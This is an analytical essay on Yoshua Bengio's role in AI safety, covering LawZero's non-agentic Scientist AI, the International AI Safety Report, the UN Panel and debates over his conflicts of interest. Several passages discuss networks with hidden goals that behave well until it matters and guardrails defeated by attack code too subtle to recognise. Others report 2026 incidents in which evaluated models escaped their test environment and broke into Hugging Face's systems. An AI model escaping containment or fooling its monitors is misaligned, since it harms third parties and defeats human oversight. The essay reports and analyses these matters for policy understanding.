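**A few lines of code could turn a predictor into an agent.** Someone could ask Scientist AI which of a thousand actions would be most likely to make them rich, use code to carry out the top answer, and then ask again. Together, the code and the predictor would pursue a goal, even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees "do not preclude" this. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to deal with it by controlling access. The public could ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. A second copy of the system would refuse questions whose answers were likely to cause harm.

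The ban would rule out a lot of legitimate forecasting, because markets, elections and wars all depend on what people do. It would also protect nobody if a thief or a hostile government obtained the system. LawZero said in its July release that its current research includes work on "agentic extensions". This objection is largely right, because even if the predictor might be safe in itself, the whole system's safety would depend on the surrounding code and on who controls it.

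A system trained only to predict well might still develop other goals, such as making the world more predictable or protecting itself to keep predicting. Bengio and colleagues reply that neither would improve its score, which depends only on data that developers fixed beforehand. A harder objection is that training might accidentally produce a network with a hidden goal that behaves well until it matters. They answer that such a network would have to keep its underestimates of harm consistent and supply explanations whose every step the estimator can score. Both would make it less accurate, which training penalises.

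They admit that this does not fully solve the problem of finding out what a model knows, since a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. There may also be a gap between training runs, because some feedback about consequences could return through developers' choices even if every run obeyed the rules. The rules let developers add the observed effects of one version to the data for a later one, and developers will naturally keep the designs that worked well. The reply is still better than a bare promise, because it identifies what the system would lose by having a hidden goal and where researchers could look for the evidence.

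**Agents may outcompete Scientist AI.** Customers pay for finished work, such as a booked flight or a working program, and a system that only estimates probabilities does not provide it. Bengio and colleagues answered in 2025 that Scientist AI could work alongside agents as a guardrail, so companies would not have to choose between them. They also argued that probabilities are enough to design good experiments, which would make Scientist AI useful in research without any agent. According to the white paper, however, if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI would average over both and would not look for an experiment to decide between them unless a scientist asked for one.

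The guardrail answers part of the commercial objection, but the estimator must understand a very capable agent's plan to judge what it would do. If an agent wrote attack code too subtle for the estimator to recognise, the guardrail would approve it even if the estimator were honest. LawZero's system therefore has to nearly match the best agents' knowledge, if not their ability to act, and LawZero has a far smaller budget than their makers. It also needs those makers, or their customers, to accept the delays and computing costs of running a second system to check the first.

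**It may arrive too late.** Bengio's 2023 forecast put human-level AI between 2028 and 2043. Product demonstrations in 2027 would come just before the early end of that range, and putting a guardrail on every powerful agent would take much more work. He told Goldman he was increasingly confident the work would take "a reasonable number of years", soon enough to matter before misaligned systems cause terrible problems. Fornasiere and colleagues plan to test each component at increasing scales, so parts of the design could be useful before the whole is ready. Contextualized data, for example, might improve an ordinary model.

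The agent incidents of 2026 probably made it easier for LawZero to raise money, but they happened before it had anything to offer against them, so its guardrail is already too late for some of the harm it is designed to prevent. Delay weakens the case for LawZero more than any of the theoretical objections do, because LawZero could be right about everything and still finish after the companies have built the systems it is meant to guard against.

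### Influence on other researchers

Adoption by other laboratories would be the best evidence that LawZero has changed how they work, but they can hardly adopt a guardrail that LawZero does not plan to demonstrate until 2027. A developer could already try contextualized data or training without feedback about consequences, but it would have to work out its own method for relabelling an enormous amount of text.

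Citations of the 2025 paper don't show whether researchers have taken up its alternative, because they may cite it only for its warnings about agents. The reference lists of LawZero's own papers show how much it took from others. The plan to question an AI about hypotheticals comes from earlier work on "oracles", systems that only answer questions. The generator and the estimator resemble earlier proposals for making AI safer through debate, and one 2025 paper in the white paper's reference list already describes a debate between a prover and an estimator. LawZero's contribution is to combine such ideas in one design and to raise the money to try it. This matters because people had discussed safe oracles for years without anything like C$300 million in funding.

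Hiring offers the clearest evidence. Six of the safety case's 16 authors work outside LawZero, four at the consultancy Arb Research and the others at Berkeley and Oxford. In 2026 LawZero also offered research places through MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety. If LawZero reaches its planned 100 employees, it will be about a quarter the size of the whole AI safety field in 2022, which was roughly estimated at 400 full-time workers. However, many of its researchers already had connections to Mila, so some might have joined Bengio's next project whatever it was. Engineers leaving a leading company to build non-agentic AI would show that LawZero had changed minds, but Bengio was still asking them to leave in October 2026.

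## The case that governments, funders, earlier researchers and events mattered more

LawZero's design is recognisably Bengio's, but other people did most of the work behind the Bletchley summit and the Report, and events gave governments reasons to listen. The case for giving those people and events most of the credit is an interpretation of the record more than a position anyone has declared, and it rests on a judgement about what would probably have happened without Bengio.

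### The officials behind Bletchley

Sunak announced a £100 million taskforce on AI in April 2023, about a month before the extinction statement, The Independent reported. According to TIME, it was modelled on Britain's vaccine taskforce and designed with the help of Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a British state research agency and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, and he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In an April essay in the *Financial Times*, Hogarth had already urged companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

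According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at their May meeting by turning from economic opportunities to risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a November summit and got each of them to agree to let his officials test new models before release.

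The meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement. Either Sunak knew about the statement before it was published, or TIME's two sources conflated separate conversations. If the sources were right about the invitation, Britain was already planning the summit when the statement came out, so the public reaction can't have led to the plan. The text itself might have prompted the plan if Sunak had seen it in advance.

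A university professor could not have negotiated that access. Even the officials dropped a request for the models' weights, which the companies regarded as their most valuable property. Still, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that it had tested 16 models within a year and found them getting more powerful "quarter by quarter". By then ministers had evidence from their own staff and did not have to rely on an outside scientist.

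Clifford led the negotiations at Bletchley, where the United States and China both signed the declaration. After the change of government, he worked on an AI plan for Labour, which also kept the institute.

Commentators at the time gave Sunak much of the credit for the summit. The writer Calum Chace called him "the man who made the summit happen" and thought its lasting legacy was that world leaders had spoken publicly about the existential risk. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cyber security agency, thought the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety" (the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*). The summit had looked less promising the week before. The Institute for Government (2023) described a turbulent run-up in which critics disliked the guest list and the focus on hypothetical risks, and Sunak "doubled down". A less committed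 Prime Minister might have let the event become an ordinary technology conference.

### The people who wrote the Report

Ilott and Leung also described the Report as something their institute had started, with Bengio as chair of the drafting team. That is the institute's own view, but the list of contributors supports much of it. The 2026 edition had 33 writers besides Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Only one of the 33 listed Mila as an affiliation. The secretariat had nine people at the British institute and five at Mila.

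Several of the writers came from organisations that study AI risk full time, such as Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others were well-known sceptics of exaggerated claims about AI, including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. The 24 senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Kapoor's co-author, Arvind Narayanan. A minister who distrusted Bengio's judgement could therefore find writers and advisers who disagreed with him.

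Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann led the writing of the January 2025 edition of the Report. The second Key Update, by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), lists them as interim leads for the 2026 edition. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then took over, and that edition appeared on schedule. No single writer seems to have been indispensable, though the Report could not have been written without a group of roughly this size and skill.

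The Chair still appoints the writers and has the final say on the text, so the mix of safety specialists and sceptics is partly his achievement. The 2026 edition also assigns him "ultimate responsibility", while noting that the report does not necessarily represent his views.

### Researchers and funders before 2023

Most of the arguments that Bengio brought to the US Senate were more than a decade old, and he has never hidden that he drew on earlier work. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. By 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved a version of it for idealised agents, and the Report discussed this kind of result three years later.

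The earlier researchers also trained people whom governments later hired. Within 11 weeks, the British taskforce's team included researchers who had worked at three nonprofit or university AI safety groups that existed before ChatGPT: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Others had experience at DeepMind or Microsoft, according to a progress report that Computer Weekly quoted. Without the safety groups, Hogarth would have had to recruit almost entirely from the companies he was supposed to test.

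Open Philanthropy had given money to all three. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had been making grants on AI risk since the mid-2010s. In 2017 it recommended $2.4 million for safety research at Bengio's own institute in Montreal, six years before he began his public warnings. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, another long-standing donor, also helped pay for LawZero's launch (Zeff, 2025, *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*).

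Critics of the field also point to its donors, and infer that they manufactured the concern. Fortune (2025), reporting on these complaints, quoted a description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI. The record fits equally well with donors paying for work on a problem they thought others were neglecting. Either way, much of the field's growth came from a few donors who acted before Bengio did.

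The researchers and funders had achieved little with governments by 2022, which weakens this case. They had arguments, some money and perhaps 400 full-time workers, but there had been no summit of world leaders and there was no state institute. Their work was ready for use in 2023, but something else had to make governments want it.

### ChatGPT as a common cause

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the obvious candidate for an event that mattered more than Bengio did. The three executives came to Downing Street because of it. When Sunak announced the summit, policymakers were in "a state of panic" over the extinction statement and were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

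ChatGPT and GPT-4 also helped to change Bengio's mind. The same products alarmed the governments he addressed, which makes his influence harder to measure. The warnings came in spring 2023 and the institutions in autumn, but that sequence would look much the same whether or not the warnings had any effect.

The release of ChatGPT probably explains why governments paid attention to AI in 2023 better than it explains why some of that attention went to catastrophic risk. A minister who tried ChatGPT early that year might have worried about jobs, school essays or falling behind the United States, and many did. Officials needed somebody to connect a program that wrote fluent prose with a possible loss of control over AI. Hinton and Bengio were unusually well placed to do this, though Russell, Hogarth and the companies' own executives were making the same connection.

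### The AI agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' normal restrictions for the test but had not told them to attack another company. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that Anthropic had also disclosed hacking incidents during its security evaluations.

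Five months earlier, the Report had described similar behaviour mostly in laboratory experiments and found that agents usually failed or got caught. Three years of essays, testimony and assessments had not made the issues urgent, but Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said that they had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks" (LawAI).

On 30 July Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Reuters that the OpenAI incident showed the need for stronger safeguards and more European self-sufficiency in AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). Seven weeks later, Germany and Canada announced their support for LawZero. A German business site presented the two countries' plan in the context of the debate about AI's dangers (Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und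 Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*), and LawZero cited "recent incidents" in the first lines of its release.

The incidents cannot explain Canada's original decision, because it had promised LawZero support early in the year, before they happened. They may well explain why Germany joined or why the sum grew. Wildberger's wish for self-sufficiency also shows that a government can treat a safety failure as a reason to build up its own industry.

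The Hugging Face break-in gave members of the US Congress a much better argument for two bills they already wanted. On 23 July two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in when they announced a bill that would require developers of powerful AI to keep the ability to shut it down. But the posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything publicly about the break-in and eight days before OpenAI did, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). In late June Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

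Within days, six other lawmakers, House members from both parties, proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. They could hardly have written a detailed audit bill from scratch in that time, so they too were probably drawing on earlier work. The incident did not persuade everyone. The Trump administration had argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive, as another article on Lieu's website noted, and its September agreement with the companies reflected that view.

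Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the dangers of AI were "real and imminent". BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, told the Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly, so ambassadors would have heard the warning that day even without Bengio.

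Bengio could explain the models' misbehaviour as someone who wasn't selling them. In his essay twelve days earlier, he traced it to the way companies train their models and wrote that the outcome was "not inevitable". The executives had an interest in treating the misbehaviour as a security problem they could fix. Bengio's account may be wrong, but a government that heard only from the companies might never have considered it.

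### What another chair would have lacked

British officials do not seem to have explained publicly why they chose Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which announced the appointment, introduced him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The government called him "one of the godfathers of AI" when Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan unveiled the Expert Advisory Panel, and in January 2025 it added that he was the most cited computer scientist in the world (UK government). These descriptions are weak evidence of motive, because officials like to advertise a chair's prizes whatever their reasons for choosing him, but they do show which of his qualities the government expected to impress people.

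Officials may also have chosen Bengio because they already knew him. He had joined the taskforce's advisory board before the summit, together with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The department said it had chosen the board after a "robust due diligence" process, so by November officials had already vetted and worked with him. In his statement in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said he was honoured and that countries needed to establish "the scientific lay of the land" before they could work together, but he gave no reason for the choice.

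Few people were as eminent as Bengio. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and rejected the fear of catastrophe, while Hinton had left Google only that May. Bengio was a university professor with no post at a company the Report would assess, though he had co-founded the Montreal company Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow later bought. Russell had no such post either, but he had argued for years that advanced AI could escape human control, so a sceptical government could have guessed his conclusions in advance. By late 2023 it could have guessed Bengio's too, though it at least knew that he had changed his mind.

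It is harder to establish that he was trusted across countries. He had worked for the Global Partnership on AI and belonged to the UN's board, which gave him contacts outside the West. The stronger evidence is his election by the members of the UN Panel, but that came in 2026. By then he had chaired the Report for more than two years, so the trust may have resulted from the job more than it helped him get it. The trust also had limits, because the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition, which he chaired.

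Another chair would probably have produced a report too, since Sunak proposed it a week before the government named Bengio, and the British secretariat would have supported anyone in the role. The contents might have differed, because the Chair decides the scope. Someone with LeCun's views could have cut loss of control to a paragraph, though Russell would surely have kept it. Bengio may also have found it easier to recruit good people, since a researcher reluctant to spend months on unpaid reviewing might agree to do it for a founder of the field, but this is untested. Britain's shortlist for the job, if it had one, would be better evidence than reasoning about his qualities.

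Bengio's fame seems to have mattered more for LawZero. Somebody else could have started a nonprofit safety laboratory, as several people had, but it is hard to imagine two governments promising such a sum to a less famous researcher for a design he had barely begun to build.

### Hinton, Russell and Rotblat

Other scientists' careers offer a rough check on this argument, and Hinton's is the closest comparison. He has a similar scientific record to Bengio's and similar fears about AI, and he began warning the public in the same spring. His 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, shared with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, gave his warnings a second wave of publicity. He has not led an institution comparable to the Report or LawZero, and no organisation would have the job of continuing his warnings if he stopped giving interviews. His lasting influence has often come through other people. Sunak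 quoted the extinction statement, which had Hinton's name near the top, Bengio adopted his argument about digital minds, and the Report received Hinton's advice.

Stuart Russell began building AI safety institutions before Bengio did, founding his Berkeley centre in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The centre is still running and has trained researchers, at least one of whom went to work for the British taskforce. He later helped start the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and is too young to judge. Russell was an eminent scientist with a respected institution and a widely read book, yet governments paid little attention until 2023. His career is good evidence that an institution can do little for a field's standing when events are against it, though it can keep people and ideas ready until events change.

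Joseph Rotblat has the longest record. He was a Polish-born physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. In 1955 he signed a manifesto against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had written and Albert Einstein had endorsed. Two years later he helped organise the first Pugwash conference, named after the Canadian village where its 22 scientists met, and he ran the organisation until 1973. The conferences let American and Soviet scientists talk privately about arms control when their governments found it difficult to do so. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and the conferences have continued since he died in 2005.

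Pugwash therefore passed the test that Bengio's newer institutions have yet to face. Its effect on policy is less certain. Many people credit it with preparing the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But the first treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments more than any conference could. The United States withdrew from the second in 2002, and Pugwash has outlasted it. Rotblat did the organising, while Einstein and Bertrand Russell, who were much more famous, gave the effort prestige. This suggests that the two roles need not belong to the same person, as they largely do in Bengio's case.

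Four careers are too few to show that warnings fade and institutions last. The four people differ in at least five ways that might matter: scientific eminence, institution-building, timing, ties to industry, and whether a frightening event occurred. Even if each were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and four careers can cover at most four. The choice of people is also biased towards success. Rotblat is remembered because Pugwash survived, while scientists whose committees soon collapsed rarely become case studies.

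The effects of Hinton's interviews and Bengio's institutions are also hard to separate, because both men have been trying to raise the standing of AI safety at the same time. No one can observe how the field would have fared with the interviews but without the institutions. The two men have not worked separately either, since Hinton advises the Report. Bengio is 16 years younger and had already spent decades running Mila, so he might have built more than Hinton whatever either of them believed about the value of warnings.

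### Why two necessary causes need not be equal

Bengio may have been essential to the Report even if nearly everything in the case against his importance is true. The Report needed a government to commission it, people to write it and a chair whom scientists and ministers would take seriously, and it might have failed if any of these had been missing.

But two causes can both be necessary to a result even if one did more of the work or would have been harder to replace. The 33 writers surely spent more hours on the 2026 edition than Bengio did, even if the Report could not have existed without him.

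Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comparable report would have had a 10% chance of appearing by 2024 without the British government, and an 80% chance without Bengio, because Britain would probably have found another chair. Since the Report did appear, removing Britain lowers the chance by 90 percentage points and removing Bengio lowers it by 20. On these numbers, both helped, but Britain made far more difference. The two reductions add up to 110 points, and would add up to 200 if each had been strictly necessary, so they can't be shares of a fixed amount of credit. For the same reason, there is no good answer to what percentage of the field's new standing belongs to Bengio, though there might be one to what would have changed without him.

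The UN's work gives some idea of how much time the British project saved. The UN Panel's preliminary report came out about two years after the interim version of Bengio's Report. If the UN would have moved at the same pace anyway, governments without the British project would have waited about two years longer for an international scientific assessment of this kind. If the British project had gone ahead without Bengio, the delay would probably have been shorter, since Hinton, Russell and several other senior advisers had the scientific reputation to chair it. Nobody can check whether governments would have trusted any of them as much.

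## Whether one person can chair scientific assessments and campaign for policy

Bengio was probably particularly valuable as a chair because so many governments would trust him, and his campaigning may put that trust at risk. Neither the Report nor the UN Panel may prescribe policies to governments. Bengio follows this rule in his work on both, but outside that work he campaigns for specific policies and leads a laboratory that raises money to reduce one of the risks they assess.

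Bengio's scientific assessment work and his campaigning came very close together between 11 September and 8 October 2026. He first published his essay tracing the summer's incidents to the way companies train agents. Five days later Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, which is working on a different way to train AI. On 21 September the UN Panel released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, and in the press release Bengio said the incident and others like it raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". Two days after that he asked the Security Council to license the most advanced AI, and in October he asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build it. The timing was partly due to the General Assembly, which brought world leaders to New York in the week of 21 September. Still, a sceptic could wonder whether the brief was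 an independent finding or part of a campaign.

The overlap is clearest for the UN Panel. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) found no public record that Britain had renewed Bengio's term as the Report's Chair after 31 March 2026.

### What Bengio asked for

France convened the Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, noted. The published text, Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, contains five main requests:

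- Developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy.
- Governments should license frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Companies should have to carry liability insurance.
- Companies should monitor and report all security incidents, with a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.
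- Countries should work together on technology that makes AI "safe by design", and guarantee it through international agreements.

He had asked the US Senate for much of this in 2023. The demand for proof before training is the hardest to apply, because the experts would have to judge a system before it existed, using its design, its data and perhaps the behaviour of smaller versions.

The last request is awkward because Bengio asked the Council to back the kind of technology that LawZero develops. In his October letter, he describes LawZero as a nonprofit "to build safe-by-design AI". He did not name it to the ambassadors in New York, and he never told them whether he was speaking for the UN Panel or for himself. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, introduced him under the headline as the co-chair of the UN's scientific panel.

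His tone also differed from the UN Panel's. He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", but conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated". The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the Panel members' brief did not predict severe loss of control, but did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The two positions are compatible if Bengio meant more incidents like the summer's, but harder to reconcile if he meant a catastrophe. However, the press release also used strong language, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

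Bengio went further in his letter to company employees than in the speech. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, since they had far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He rejected the claim that American companies must reach self-improving AI before China does. He also wrote that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time, although he co-chairs a panel that exists to inform governments.

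The letter's language is far from that of an assessment. Its statement that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is a value judgement, which no amount of evidence could establish. Taken literally, it would also rule out LawZero's own guardrail, which has a threshold for acceptable risk.

The letter is partly a recruiting advertisement. Bengio told readers that Canada and Germany had "committed more than $200 million", which is roughly C$300 million converted to US dollars but omits the "up to", and that LawZero had a plan "to secure billions more". He wrote that it lacked time "and people like you". Companies still design most of the safety tests for their own models, so those tests may get worse if their most careful employees leave, a risk he did not dwell on.

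Bengio kept campaigning through the autumn. In October he wrote an article for *The Economist* with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and in November he called for mandatory audits of AI companies.

### How the United States and China responded

At the UN Security Council, the United States rejected the kind of international control that Bengio had just requested. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). He instead offered America's allies a share in the benefits.

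China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against great powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said it was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. These positions seem to support Bengio, but China also called for more open-source cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 request that the Senate deny unlicensed people access to the most advanced models and their source code.

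In these accounts, neither country questioned Bengio's impartiality. They disagreed about who should control AI, and probably would have no matter who opened the meeting.

The other speakers made Bengio look less like an outlier. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted a system for reporting incidents. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not ignore the heads of the AI companies "because they are right". He was relying on people who appeared to be arguing against their own commercial interest, which tends to be persuasive. Bengio's requests, by contrast, would help his own laboratory. (Critics who think the companies' warnings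 are marketing would say that the executives weren't arguing against their interest at all.)

### The money behind the assessors

Two days after the speech, Ahmed published an investigation in the British newspaper *Byline Times*. Its central claim is that the UN Panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest exists whenever somebody could gain from a biased judgement, whether or not they make one, so acknowledging a conflict does not amount to admitting bias.

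First-hand documents confirm several links between LawZero's donors and the companies:

- LawZero named Jaan Tallinn among its first donors. Anthropic named him as the lead investor when it announced a $124 million funding round in 2021. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.
- LawZero also named Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The foundation published its own $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Anthropic listed Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, among the investors of 2021.
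- Schmidt Sciences, another of LawZero's first donors, is a philanthropy associated with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) noted. Anthropic listed him as an investor in the same round.

These donors funded LawZero, not the UN Panel, so they are connected to the Panel through Bengio. The only private donor the Panel's secretariat has thanked is the Omidyar Network Fund, and this is not evidence that the fund has a stake in any AI company. The secretariat's acknowledgments do show a link unrelated to technology investors, since Germany helps fund the Panel and has also promised money to its co-chair's laboratory.

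Conflicts of this kind occur throughout the field. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Further philanthropic money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the people who scrutinise these companies will have more to spend if the companies prosper.

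It is less obvious which way such money would push Bengio. He supports compulsory licences, insurance and a slower race, from which an investor in Anthropic has little to gain, so any donors who hoped to buy leniency have not got it. But the more seriously governments take loss of control, the easier it is for LawZero, which promises to prevent it, to raise "billions more". If the UN Panel does exaggerate loss of control, as critics complain, Bengio's fundraising is therefore a much more plausible motive than his donors' investments.

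Bengio wrote in the October letter that LawZero and groups like it "answer to no shareholders". That is true, but the statement leaves out donors and governments, both of which LawZero depends on.

Kahl found a similar overlap in public money in Britain. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". That is reasonable enough, since the Chair needed researchers and writers who answered to him. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

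In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which also runs the secretariat of the Report. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. The government told the Lords that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", but it did not answer a question about what interests the members had declared or whether any had withdrawn from discussions.

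Kahl argues that a procurement office can properly check a contract, and a grant panel an application, without anyone examining how one person's roles combine. He does not accuse Bengio of any wrongdoing.

### Does advocacy weaken an assessor's authority?

The critics make different parts of this argument, and none seems to have set out the whole of it. A full version would have four premises:

1. Readers of an assessment have to trust some judgements that they cannot check.
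2. The chair influences those judgements.
3. Campaigning for a policy gives the chair a reason to prefer findings that support it.
4. Readers know about the campaign and trust the assessment less because of it.

The first three suggest that the findings may be biased. The fourth would damage the assessment even if they were perfectly fair.

Readers must take some of the Report's judgements on trust, because they can look up the sources it cites but not those its writers considered and left out. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the UN Panel had not explained how it chose its priorities or settled disagreements. They observed that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They did not doubt those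 members' integrity, but pointed out that readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from a careful ranking of priorities or from who happened to be on the Panel.

Bengio had far more influence over the Report, where he had the final say, than he has as one of the UN Panel's two co-chairs. The Panel's first brief, in September, is a small test of his influence there. It covered a loss-of-control incident, though loss of control was not on the Panel's July list of possible subjects. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson asked in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) why the members had chosen this incident over all others. The likely reason is that OpenAI disclosed it three weeks after the list came out, and a scientific panel on AI would have looked negligent if it had ignored it.

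Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about the framing. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do, because the developers gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, which made a harmful shortcut the logical route. They think the members presented a company's failure of oversight as a mystery about the model, and gave too little attention to holding the company liable. They also object to saying that agents "willingly" took a risk or made a "sacrifice", because an agent's written reasoning reflects plausible text more than a mind. The members had warned that such words were only shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues found the rest of the brief less careful. Bengio's essay that month had "lying" and "cheating" in its title, so its language does resemble the brief's, although the same words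 are common throughout AI safety research.

Bengio and the brief differ on liability, however. The members wrote that applying liability law to advanced AI "raises difficult questions about causation", about what counts as reasonable care and about losses too large for one firm to cover. Two days later Bengio asked the Security Council for compulsory liability insurance, which put him closer to the UN Panel's critics than to its brief. If he had been able to write his policies into the brief, one would expect to find them in what it says about liability.

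The argument that Bengio's other work biases him as a chair is much stronger against his laboratory, LawZero, than against his campaigning. He believed that loss of control was a serious danger before he campaigned about it, and a chair who held the same belief privately would have the same bias, which would be harder to detect. Campaigning does make it harder for him to change his mind, since he would have to do it in front of everyone he had tried to persuade, though he has done it once already. With LawZero, money and jobs are also at stake. If the UN Panel found that ordinary cybersecurity was enough to contain agents, he would be embarrassed as a campaigner and could also lose his laboratory's funding.

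The best-known experiment on whether people trust a scientist less for advocating had mixed results. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility did not suffer when he called for action in general, or even for limits on emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. People may object less to a scientist's advocacy than to a particular policy. But the participants were judging one statement by a stranger, which is quite different from a government deciding whether to rely on a chair.

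### Safeguards, and the case for speaking out

The United Nations says Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. According to Kahl, officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from decisions. He considers this process a good example. But the check took place before February 2026, and Germany made its promise to LawZero in September, so officials could not have considered that sum, the largest now at stake, unless Bengio updated his declaration.

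The declarations were also unpublished when Tucker and colleagues assessed the preliminary report in July. They compared practices at other bodies: the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' individual forms, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. They want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules for recusal. Such rules would suit Bengio's case well, because he could leave the passages on training methods and non-agentic AI to other members and still chair the rest.

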